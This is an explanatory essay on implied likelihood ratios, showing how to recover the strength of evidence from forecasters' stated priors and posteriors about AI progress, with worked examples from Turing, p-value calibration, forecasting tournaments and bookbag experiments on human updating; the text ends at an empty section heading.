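# Implied likelihood ratios in AI forecasts: recovering the strength of evidence from a stated prior and posterior

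## What is an implied likelihood ratio and how is it calculated?

An implied likelihood ratio measures how strong someone's evidence must have been to move them from one probability to another. People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes publish both probabilities. They might start with a historical frequency, such as how often ambitious research fields reach their central goal, and finish with a different figure after looking at what AI systems can do. Comparing the two figures gives the strength of the evidence. For example, moving from 1% to 20% implies a likelihood ratio of about 25. A reader can then ask whether the evidence the forecaster cites is that strong.

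The calculation reverses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces this practice to a 1950 book by the statistician I. J. Good, who fixed the final belief and the strength of the evidence and solved for the starting belief. Some statisticians object that this lets people choose whatever starting belief produces the answer they want. That objection is weaker here because the forecaster has already published both beliefs, so only the strength of the evidence is unknown.

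### The terms and the formula

The prior is the probability a forecaster gives a claim before counting a specified body of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterward. The prior doesn't have to be estimated first. A forecaster can work it out years after reading the evidence, as long as they manage to leave that evidence out of the estimate.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4, and a probability of 1% gives odds of 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, or 1 to 99. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

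The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false ("Bayes factor" means the same thing here). Alan Turing (2015) gives an example with invented statistics in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which he wrote during the Second World War. In it, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of something else. The news that a man died in bed therefore has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(1/4), or about 2.7, in favour of heart failure.

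To see how the three quantities fit together, write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Bayes' theorem applies to the claim and equally to its negation:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

P(not-H given E) = P(not-H) × P(E given not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is fortunate because people rarely have any idea what it is. What remains is the odds form of the theorem:

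posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Turing's dead man had prior odds of 1/4, so the posterior odds are 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3, a probability of 40%. A reader of forecasts has the two sets of odds and lacks the third term, so the formula to use is

implied likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

For a prior of 1% and a posterior of 20%, this is 0.25/0.0101 = 24.75, or about 25.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Take 10,000 claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, so that 100 are true and 9,900 are false. Suppose the evidence appears for all 100 true claims. If 20% of the claims with the evidence are true, then 400 false claims must also have it. The evidence appears in 100% of the true cases and 400/9,900, or about 4%, of the false ones, so it is about 25 times as common when the claim is true.

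### Why not just divide the probabilities?

Dividing 20% by 1% is easier to do in one's head and gives 20, which is close to the likelihood ratio of about 25. The shortcut works when both probabilities are small, because the odds of an unlikely claim are nearly the same as its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from mortality data. A randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying during 2000, and one aged 75 or over had an 8.2% chance. The ratio of the probabilities is 9.4 and the likelihood ratio is 10.1.

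The likelihood ratio equals the ratio of probabilities (posterior/prior) multiplied by (1 − prior)/(1 − posterior). The shortcut of using the ratio of probabilities alone omits the second factor, which is 1.24 for a move from 1% to 20% but 5 for a move from 50% to 90%. In the latter case the shortcut is badly wrong, because it gives 1.8 while the odds go from 1 to 9. From a prior of 50%, the shortcut can never give more than 2, however strong the evidence, since no probability exceeds 100%. It also treats a claim and its negation differently. When the claim rises from 50% to 90%, its negation falls from 50% to 10%. The probabilities change by a factor of 1.8 for the claim and 5 for its negation, while the odds change by a factor of 9 for both.

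Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, define the Bayes factor as posterior odds over prior odds, as above, but argue that the ratio of posterior to prior probability is the simpler and better-behaved measure of evidence. They also deny that the size of a Bayes factor tells us how strong the evidence is, since they doubt that a universal scale for evidence exists. They may be right about statistical practice in general, but here we only want to compare a published change in a forecast with how probable the cited evidence was if the claim is true and if it is false. The ratio of odds equals the quotient of those two probabilities, while the ratio of probabilities contains P(E), which depends on the prior.

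### The ceiling that makes the number testable

A ratio of 25 is hard to have intuitions about. It becomes easier to judge once we notice that the evidence can't be more than certain if the claim is true. The top of the likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1, and so a ratio of L is possible only if

P(E given not-H) ≤ 1/L

To justify a move from 1% to 20%, the evidence must have had at most a 4% chance of appearing if the claim is false. That limit is lower if the evidence was not certain to appear when the claim is true. For example, evidence with a 50% chance of appearing if the claim is true must have a chance of 2% or less if it is false.

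Another of Turing's examples meets the ceiling exactly. Turing supposes that 20% of men live to 70, and that 50% of men aged 52 do. Learning that a man has reached 52 therefore raises the probability that he will live to 70 from 20% to 50%, an implied ratio of 4. Every man who reaches 70 was once 52, so the evidence is certain if the claim is true, and the share of men dying before 70 who reach 52 should equal the ceiling of a quarter. On Turing's figures, 40% of all men reach 52, and half of those live to 70. The other half, 20% of all men, are a quarter of the 80% who die before 70.

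| Prior | Posterior | Implied likelihood ratio | Posterior ÷ prior | Highest possible chance of the evidence if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10.1 | 10 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 111 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 5.2 | 5 | 19% |
| 1% | 20% | 24.75 | 20 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 99 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.75 | 4 | 21% |
| 10% | 50% | 9 | 5 | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 81 | 9 | 1.2% |
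| 20% | 50% | 4 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 11% |

When a forecaster lowers their probability, the ratio is below 1 and sets a ceiling on how likely the evidence was to appear if the claim is true. Going from 20% to 1% implies a ratio of about 0.04, so that chance is at most about 4%.

The 4% test is too easy to pass if we describe the evidence in enough detail, because its probability is then tiny whether or not the claim is true. The exact text of this year's AI papers, for example, was extremely improbable either way. A more useful test is how often a person would meet evidence at least this persuasive, of any kind, if the claim were false. That frequency has the same upper limit, 1/L. The limit follows from Turing's wartime result that the average Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes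 Factors* (Okada, 2026) gives a two-line proof of this result.

When a claim is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour averages at most 1. For example, suppose a loaded die lands on six one time in three. Each six then has a ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and every other result has a ratio of 4/5. If the die is in fact fair, the average ratio is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Ratios of 25 or more can therefore turn up in at most 4% of the cases where a claim is false, because any more would pull the average above 1. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that this limit still holds when someone keeps collecting data and stops as soon as the evidence looks strong, which is roughly how people follow the news about AI.

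The limit fails if the probabilities behind the ratio are wrong, usually because someone has overlooked some of the ways the claim could be false. Turing imagines three enciphered messages that all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guesses a prior of 1 in 5,000,000 for a rule that forces this. Under pure chance the coincidence has a probability of 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million, so the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Turing then calls the argument partly fallacious because chance and the rule aren't the only options. For instance, VG might stand for some common pair of letters. Suppose that one cipher in a million is of some overlooked type that always produces the pattern. The ratio can then be no more than about a million, and the odds drop to about 5 to 1 against the rule. Larger ratios depend more on unlisted possibilities like this.

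### Log-odds and several pieces of evidence

Evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. In *Weight of Evidence*, I. J. Good calls this logarithm the weight of evidence, so initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. The weight a forecast implies is therefore the logarithm of its implied likelihood ratio. Turing and Good measured weight in decibans, which are ten times the logarithm to base 10. A probability of 1% is about −20 decibans and 20% is about −6, so raising a forecast from 1% to 20% implies about 14 decibans of evidence. Good thought one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can notice.

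Others count in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so a ratio of 25 is about 4.6 bits. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* notes that either scale has the advantage of not squashing the differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes a ratio of about 10, even though the probability rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

Ratios for successive pieces of evidence multiply because the posterior after one piece is the prior for the next. A forecaster who goes from 1% to 20% and later from 20% to 50% has relied on ratios of 24.75 and 4. Their product is 99, which is the ratio for going from 1% to 50% directly.

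The second ratio in such a chain must compare how probable the second piece of evidence is, given the first, when the claim is true and when it is false. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) includes this requirement in its addition rule for weights. Multiplying ratios assessed separately is safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Turing states this assumption when he adds two more facts about the dead man, that his father died of heart failure (a ratio of 2.4) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). The product of all three ratios is 64, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 16 to 1.

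Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, start with a 2.5% chance that a patient has glaucoma, an eye disease. They multiply the odds by 6.25 for high pressure in the eye, by 20 for visible damage where the optic nerve enters it, and by 20 again for an abnormal scan of the nerve fibres, which raises the chance to 98.7%. But a patient with visible nerve damage will probably have an abnormal scan anyway, so the scan should multiply the odds by less than 20. *Honey authenticity*, an article on detecting adulterated honey, describes the cautious approach of counting only one of two closely related findings. Leaving out the scan lowers the glaucoma estimate to 79%.

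An implied ratio covers all the evidence taken together, so overlap between items doesn't distort it. But a reader who gives each cited item its own ratio and multiplies them to see whether they reach 25 can count the same evidence twice. If one item is a jump in test scores and another is a survey of researchers who shortened their forecasts because of those scores, much of the survey's evidence is already in the scores.

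### When the calculation is valid

The formula returns a number for any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, even if they are unrelated. The number describes someone's evidence only if four conditions hold.

The prior and posterior must concern the same event. This matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, because definitions differ. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The report's prior can't be compared with a posterior for a weaker kind of AI.

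The prior and posterior must have the same horizon, the date by which the event has to happen. Suppose the base rate is 1% a year and a forecaster gives a 20% probability for the next ten years. Dividing the odds for 20% by the odds for 1% gives a ratio of about 25. But 1% a year compounds to 9.6% over ten years, so the correct ratio is only about 2.4.

The prior and posterior must come from the same person, or the person giving the posterior must accept the other's prior as their own. If Ann's prior is 1% and Bob's posterior is 20%, the resulting ratio of about 25 combines the effect of Bob's evidence with any earlier disagreement between them. If Bob's own prior was 10%, his ratio would be only 2.25. Davidson used 2036 as the horizon partly to allow comparison with an earlier estimate by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, of more than 10% for "transformative" AI within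 20 years of 2016. Both forecasts run to 2036, but they come from different people and concern different events, so they can't be used to calculate an implied ratio.

Finally, the prior must leave out the evidence in question. Good gives the example of a criminal trial, where the initial probability of guilt is far smaller if the accused is a random person in the world than if we already know they live in the village where the crime took place. Either prior is fine, but someone who uses the second can't then count living in the village as evidence. Published priors are often unclear about what they include. Davidson, by contrast, states that the prior includes the years, researchers and computing power that have gone into AI and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, but excludes what AI systems have achieved and when AI researchers expect AGI.

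Davidson's central result is an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Adding the assumption that AGI has still not arrived by 2025 lowers this to 4.6%, an implied likelihood ratio of 0.55. A forecaster who starts from 8% should therefore count those extra years without AGI as evidence against AGI by 2036, but one who starts from 4.6% should not count them again.

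## How strong is the evidence that AI forecasts cite?

Checking an implied likelihood ratio of 25 requires a separate estimate of how strong the cited evidence is, which might come out at 3 or 3,000. One way to make that estimate is to compare the evidence with other evidence whose strength is already known. Another is to ask how often such evidence misleads people, and a third is to look up what rival forecasters expected before the evidence arrived. These estimates are rough, but they can still show that a forecast needs evidence ten times stronger than what it cites.

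### Verbal scales and p-values

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, labeled ranges of the likelihood ratio in words. Kass and Raftery's *Bayes Factors* (1995) gives a simplified version of his scale and their own modified version.

| Jeffreys: ratio | Jeffreys: description | Kass and Raftery: ratio | Kass and Raftery: description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
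| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Decisive | Over 150 | Very strong |

A ratio of 25 is strong on both scales. The labels describe only the strength of the evidence, so a claim can remain unlikely even when the evidence for it is "decisive". A ratio of 100, which earns that label, raises a claim's probability from 0.1% to only 9%. Kass and Raftery present the categories as a rough description of scientific standards, and mention an argument that forensic evidence alone can settle a criminal trial only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

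The scales describe how much evidence people in a field like to have, but not how much a particular finding supplies. P-values are more helpful for that, because many readers have a feel for how strong a "statistically significant" result is. The philosopher William MacAskill has used both kinds of benchmark to judge claims about our place in history. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) shows that a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.5, rather than the 20 it might suggest.

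To see why, imagine a long series of drug trials. If a drug does nothing, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 1% of them fall between 0.04 and 0.05. If a drug works very well, most p-values are far smaller than 0.04 and few fall in that interval. If it barely works, the p-values look much like those of a useless drug. Even the effect size that puts the most trials in the interval puts only 3.7% of them there, so the ratio can't exceed 3.7. Researchers don't know the effect size beforehand, and allowing for a reasonable spread of sizes lowers the limit further, to

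highest likelihood ratio = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 2.5 for a p-value of 0.05, 8 for 0.01 and 53 for 0.001. A ratio of 25 needs a p-value of about 0.0025.

The figure of 20 is roughly the upper limit when we know only that the p-value was below 0.05, since that includes results far below it. If half the drugs are useless, Sellke and colleagues calculate that at least 4.8% of the trials with p-values below 0.05 involve useless drugs, which allows odds of up to 20 to 1 that a drug works. But someone who knows that the p-value was 0.049 has to use the smaller limit.

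Most evidence about AI has no p-value, and the formula applies only to tests of a precise hypothesis such as "no effect", but the formula still gives a sense of scale. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 20% is relying on evidence about ten times as strong as the evidence from a drug trial that only just reaches statistical significance.

### Why hearing a name is such strong evidence

Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that we encounter evidence with far larger likelihood ratios every day. Xu puts the prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu at 1 to 1,000,000. Once he has said his name, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. The implied ratio is 20 million. Xu thinks that reading the name of a country's capital on Wikipedia, or hearing someone say they can juggle, is also very strong evidence. If he is right, an AI forecast that implies a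 ratio of 25 needs much weaker evidence than these everyday examples provide.

But the ratio for a name is so large mainly because there are so many names. Suppose one person in 20 gives a false name, chosen evenly from a million possibilities. Someone who isn't called Mark Xu then claims to be Mark Xu one time in 20 million, while a real Mark Xu says so 19 times in 20, so the ratio is 19 million. If the same people answer a yes-or-no question and lie just as often, a "yes" has a ratio of only 19, because a liar has only one false answer to choose from. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a half-joking reply to Xu, puts the ratio below 2 when someone says they aren't evil, since evil people would say the same.

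"AGI will arrive by 2040" is a yes-or-no claim, so mistaken arguments for it all support the same conclusion as a correct one would. False names, by contrast, are spread over a million possibilities.

Some evidence about AI is very strong. If a model produces a long mathematical proof and a computer program checks every step, an observer can be almost certain that the model is able to produce such proofs. A likelihood ratio in the thousands or millions is reasonable for that claim. But the proof is evidence about AGI by 2040 only to the extent that the model's present ability is. Suppose this level of mathematical skill had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AGI arrives by 2040, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The proof then has a likelihood ratio of 3 for AGI by 2040. A thousand more proofs of the same difficulty would make us surer of the skill but couldn't raise the ratio above 3. The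 proof is stronger evidence for forecasts about something close to the observed skill, such as next year's score on a harder mathematics test.

Surveys of researchers are more like the yes-or-no answers, but the researchers may also all be wrong in the same direction. Trend lines are hard to classify because a long, steady trend can be strong evidence about the next point on the line but weak evidence about an event when nobody knows what score the event requires.

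Marcello Herreshoff, commenting on Xu's argument, points out that it is also easier to make an improbable claim likely than to make a likely claim certain. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no driving licence can make us more than 99.9% sure of its owner's name. Most AI forecasts are far from that limit. Xu's argument therefore shows that moving from 1% to 20% isn't unreasonable in itself, but not that any particular evidence about AI justifies the move.

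### How often would a wrong argument convince people?

Suppose the people assessing a certain kind of argument are convinced by one in 20 of the wrong ones. Their being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(1/20) = 20, which it reaches only if they accept every correct argument. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation for experiments. Before the data come in, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the chance of detecting a real effect divided by the chance of a false alarm. A test that detects half of all real effects and gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect has a ratio of 10.

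This ceiling applies however large the numbers inside the argument are. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

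Ord and colleagues suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

In the same example, assume that a flawed argument doesn't change readers' probability of the catastrophe, so their prior was one in 1,000. Taken at face value, the report has a likelihood ratio of about a million to one against the catastrophe. Once readers allow for flaws, the ratio falls to a thousand to one, the reciprocal of the chance that the argument is flawed.

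Flaws are more common than that in many fields. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a disaster was below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which limits its likelihood ratio to about 330. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case. At an error rate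 of 1% per step, which seems generous for an argument about the future of AI, a 30-step argument would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

The ceiling depends on how often wrong arguments convince people, which is easy to confuse with how often convincing arguments are wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 claims with a prior of 1%, each with an argument in its favour. Assessors accept the arguments for all 100 true claims and for one in 20 of the 9,900 false ones, which is 495. Of the 595 arguments that convince them, 83% are wrong. A forecaster who instead says that a convincing argument for such a claim has only a 5% chance of being flawed has already moved from 1% to about 95%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. The two rates are nearly equal in the collider example only because its conclusion, that no disaster would happen, was already very likely.

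Independent checks raise the ceiling. Adding a second assessor with the same error rate raises it from 20 to 400 if the two make mistakes independently, but only to 40 if the second would repeat half of the first one's mistakes. Ord and colleagues describe a safety report for the Large Hadron Collider that uses backup arguments in this way. The report argues that any black holes the machine made would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, it argues, they would have an electric charge. Similar black holes from cosmic rays would also be charged, which would have made them stop inside ordinary matter and do visible harm there. A third argument, from the observed ages of dense stars, covers the case where both fail. Few arguments about AI have backups of this kind, and when they do, the argument and its backups often share assumptions about how progress will continue.

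### What did rival forecasters expect?

After seeing a piece of evidence, it is hard to judge how surprising it was. Probabilities published beforehand avoid this problem. Kass and Raftery note that a Bayes factor can be read as measuring how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. We can compare two groups of forecasters in the same way, by dividing the probability one group gave to what happened by the probability the other group gave.

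From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the first results. Three of the AI questions asked about scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

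| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Someone who trusted the two groups equally on AI progress before the gold medal should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 after it. The medal doesn't multiply the odds of an AI catastrophe by 3.7. To work out how much it changes those odds, we would need the probability of a gold medal if AI eventually causes a catastrophe and the probability if it doesn't, and the tournament's figures include neither. If two people gave the medal the same probability, it doesn't favour either of them, however much they disagree about the danger of AI.

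The medal could still matter indirectly if more accurate forecasters had different views on catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the two, none of them statistically significant. The experts' advantage also disappears across all 38 resolved questions, on which the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more short-term tournaments to find out which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on long-term questions. That is sensible, but this tournament's first results do little to show which kinds those are.

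The ratio of 2.5 between the averages in the last row measures how the groups did on a typical question, not how well they predicted all four outcomes together. That comparison needs joint likelihoods, which depend on how closely each group thought the outcomes were linked. If each group considered them independent, we can multiply the probabilities, which gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65. If each group instead thought that any future with the olympiad medal would also have the three high scores, the joint probabilities are 8.6% and 2.3%, and the ratio is only 3.7. The published figures fit either case, so we can't determine from them which ratio is right.

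Probabilities stated in advance limit how far one result can move a forecast. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 2.3% chance of the olympiad medal. If we treat the group as one person and assume that every future with AGI by 2030 also has the medal, the medal can raise the 1% to at most 1/2.3, or 43%, an implied ratio of 76. Someone who started from these two figures and now gives 60% must either have learned something else or no longer accept the original figures. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the medal could easily arrive without AGI by 2030.

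More recent results also exceeded expectations. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

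Most of these forecasts are single numbers, so we can't get likelihood ratios from them. Someone who forecasts 32% might give a 10% chance of reaching 94%, or almost no chance. Todd did give a probability in one case, 7% for AI solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the likelihood ratio would favor a rival who had given 50% over Todd by about 7 to 1, and even a rival who was certain by only about 14 to 1. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that this would happen around 2054, which is a good reason not to treat agreement among researchers as a thousand separate opinions.

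Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The developments that came faster than expected are therefore stronger evidence about when AI will be able to do most cognitive work than about when it will transform the economy.

Group averages also hide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a later panel's typical forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, was low, but that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, so "superforecasters were wrong" describes that quarter poorly.

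### What happens when the evidence is combined?

Forecasters usually cite many pieces of evidence, which can be very strong together even if each is weak. A likelihood ratio of 2 is "not worth more than a bare mention" on either verbal scale, but ten independent items of that strength have a combined ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. That would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 91%.

The result is very different if the items may share a source. Suppose each item has an 80% chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Usually the ten items are independent, but there is some chance that they all repeat a single source, in which case they are all favourable or all unfavourable. The table shows the combined ratio when all ten are favourable.

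| Chance that all ten items repeat one source | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 91% |
| 1% | 28 | 22% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 2 | 2.0% |

A 1% chance that the ten items share a source removes almost all of the extra strength. If the claim is false, ten independent items would all be favourable only about once in 9,500 cases, but ten items from a single source would all be favourable in 40% of cases. So when ten items all support a false claim, they probably come from one source, even though shared sources are rare. Changing the 80% and 40% I chose for the example would change the exact figures but not the overall effect.

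Dependence can also be hard to notice when the items look like separate observations. Xu suggests that a stock trader could find enough evidence to be 50% sure of being in the top 1%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 99 from a prior of 1%. Satvik Beri, a data scientist, objects that a year of excellent returns wouldn't be enough, because market conditions can suit one strategy for a long time, so twelve good months may reflect a single piece of luck. Beri thinks people are often underconfident because they round strong evidence down, and often overconfident because they add up many small items without accounting for correlations.

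The AI results that surprised Todd are similarly connected. Todd writes that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, and scores on several tests exceeded his forecasts. Suppose one forecaster had given the faster trend a 50% chance of lasting and a rival had been certain of it, while both agreed on what each trend would mean for every test. The results could favor the rival by a likelihood ratio of at most 2, however many tests there were. More record scores would raise the ratio further only if some of them surprised even people who already expected the faster trend.

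## How accurately do people and AI models update when the right answer is known?

If a forecast implies a likelihood ratio of 25 and a reader thinks the cited evidence supports a ratio of only 5, the reader may have misjudged the evidence. Since the 1960s, psychologists have avoided this problem by giving people evidence whose true likelihood ratio can be calculated with simple arithmetic, then comparing it with the ratio that people's answers imply.

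### Bookbags and poker chips

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) tested how far people revise their probabilities when the correct revision is known. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an early version with five University of Michigan students. The experimenter showed a student ten bags of 100 poker chips and said how many bags were mostly red and how many mostly blue. The student also knew whether the mix was 70 to 30 or 60 to 40. The experimenter then drew 20 chips from one bag, putting each chip back before drawing the next. After every draw, the student gave a probability for each kind of bag.

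With a 70–30 mix, each red chip multiplies the odds of a mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so

true likelihood ratio = (7/3)^(red chips − blue chips)

The accuracy ratio is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio implied by a student's answer, divided by the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio. It is 1 for someone who judges the evidence correctly and 0 for someone who ignores it. A person with an accuracy ratio of 0.5 treats a likelihood ratio of 25 as if it were 5, its square root.

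*Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019) quotes an example from Edwards in which someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones from one of two equally likely urns, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. The true likelihood ratio is (7/3)^4, or about 30, so the mostly red urn has a 97% probability. Most people say 70% or 80%, though 70% would be correct after a single red chip. Their answers imply a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 to 4 and an accuracy ratio of 0.25 to 0.41.

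Edwards calls this tendency to revise too little "conservatism". When the correct probability was above 99.9%, his students typically gave 80% to 90%, an accuracy ratio of about 0.3 at best. Four of the five students answered as if the 70–30 bags had a mix between 50–50 and 56–44.

The accuracy ratio also varied widely between people, from 0.15 to 0.76 in a follow-up with 15 students. Given evidence with a true likelihood ratio of 25, the most cautious student would have updated as if the ratio were 1.6, and the least cautious as if it were 12. Students who reported probabilities, the format AI forecasters usually publish, were more conservative than those who reported odds, perhaps because probabilities leave little room for movement near 100%.

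The 1966 paper found that conservatism didn't depend on the prior, and that it was smaller when each chip was weaker evidence.

### Separating the evidence from the prior

The accuracy ratio has a flaw when the prior isn't 50%. Someone can reach the wrong posterior by misjudging the evidence or by giving the prior too much or too little weight. In 1980 the economist David Grether separated the two errors with a regression, which in its general form is

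ln(posterior odds) = a + c × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds) + error

The coefficient c measures how much weight people give the evidence. It is 1 if they weight it correctly, below 1 if they infer too little from it and above 1 if they infer too much. The coefficient d does the same for the prior, and a value below 1 is called base-rate neglect. The constant a measures any general leaning towards one answer. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem has c = d = 1 and a = 0.

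An implied likelihood ratio mixes the two errors as well. Leaving out the constant and the error term, Grether's equation gives

implied likelihood ratio = (true likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^(d − 1)

Suppose a forecaster has a prior of 1% and a d of 0.6. Evidence with a true ratio of 1 should leave the forecast unchanged, but this forecaster would move to about 6%, an implied ratio of 6.3. A high implied ratio can therefore arise partly because the forecaster gives the prior too little weight.

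Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers with bookbag-style experiments and estimated both coefficients.

| Coefficient | All experiments | Experiments that paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c, evidence shown all at once | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| c, evidence shown in stages | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| c, only one chip or card | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| d | 0.60 | 0.43 |

People usually give too little weight to both the evidence and the prior. Payment helped them use the evidence but not the prior. These averages can't be used to correct a published forecast, because the two columns give very different answers. With the first column's weights, 0.20 on the evidence and 0.60 on the prior, a move from 1% to 20% requires evidence with a true likelihood ratio of about 950. With the second column's 0.38 and 0.43, it requires a ratio of only about 5. Both calculations also apply the results far outside the 30% to 70% range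 of priors that Edwards and Grether used.

Conservatism is worst for large samples, because people attend to the proportion of chips of each colour and not enough to their number. Benjamin describes a study in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked about two decks, one with two thirds of its cards marked "a" and the other with one third. For samples of 4 to 2, 8 to 4 and 40 to 20 in favour of "a", the correct probabilities of the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, as the true likelihood ratio rises from 4 to about a million. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%.

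Feedback doesn't clearly fix people's tendency to update too little (conservatism). The psychologists Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But the participants then updated too much on a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right. They had apparently learned to give more extreme answers without getting better at judging evidence.

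### Weak evidence has the opposite effect

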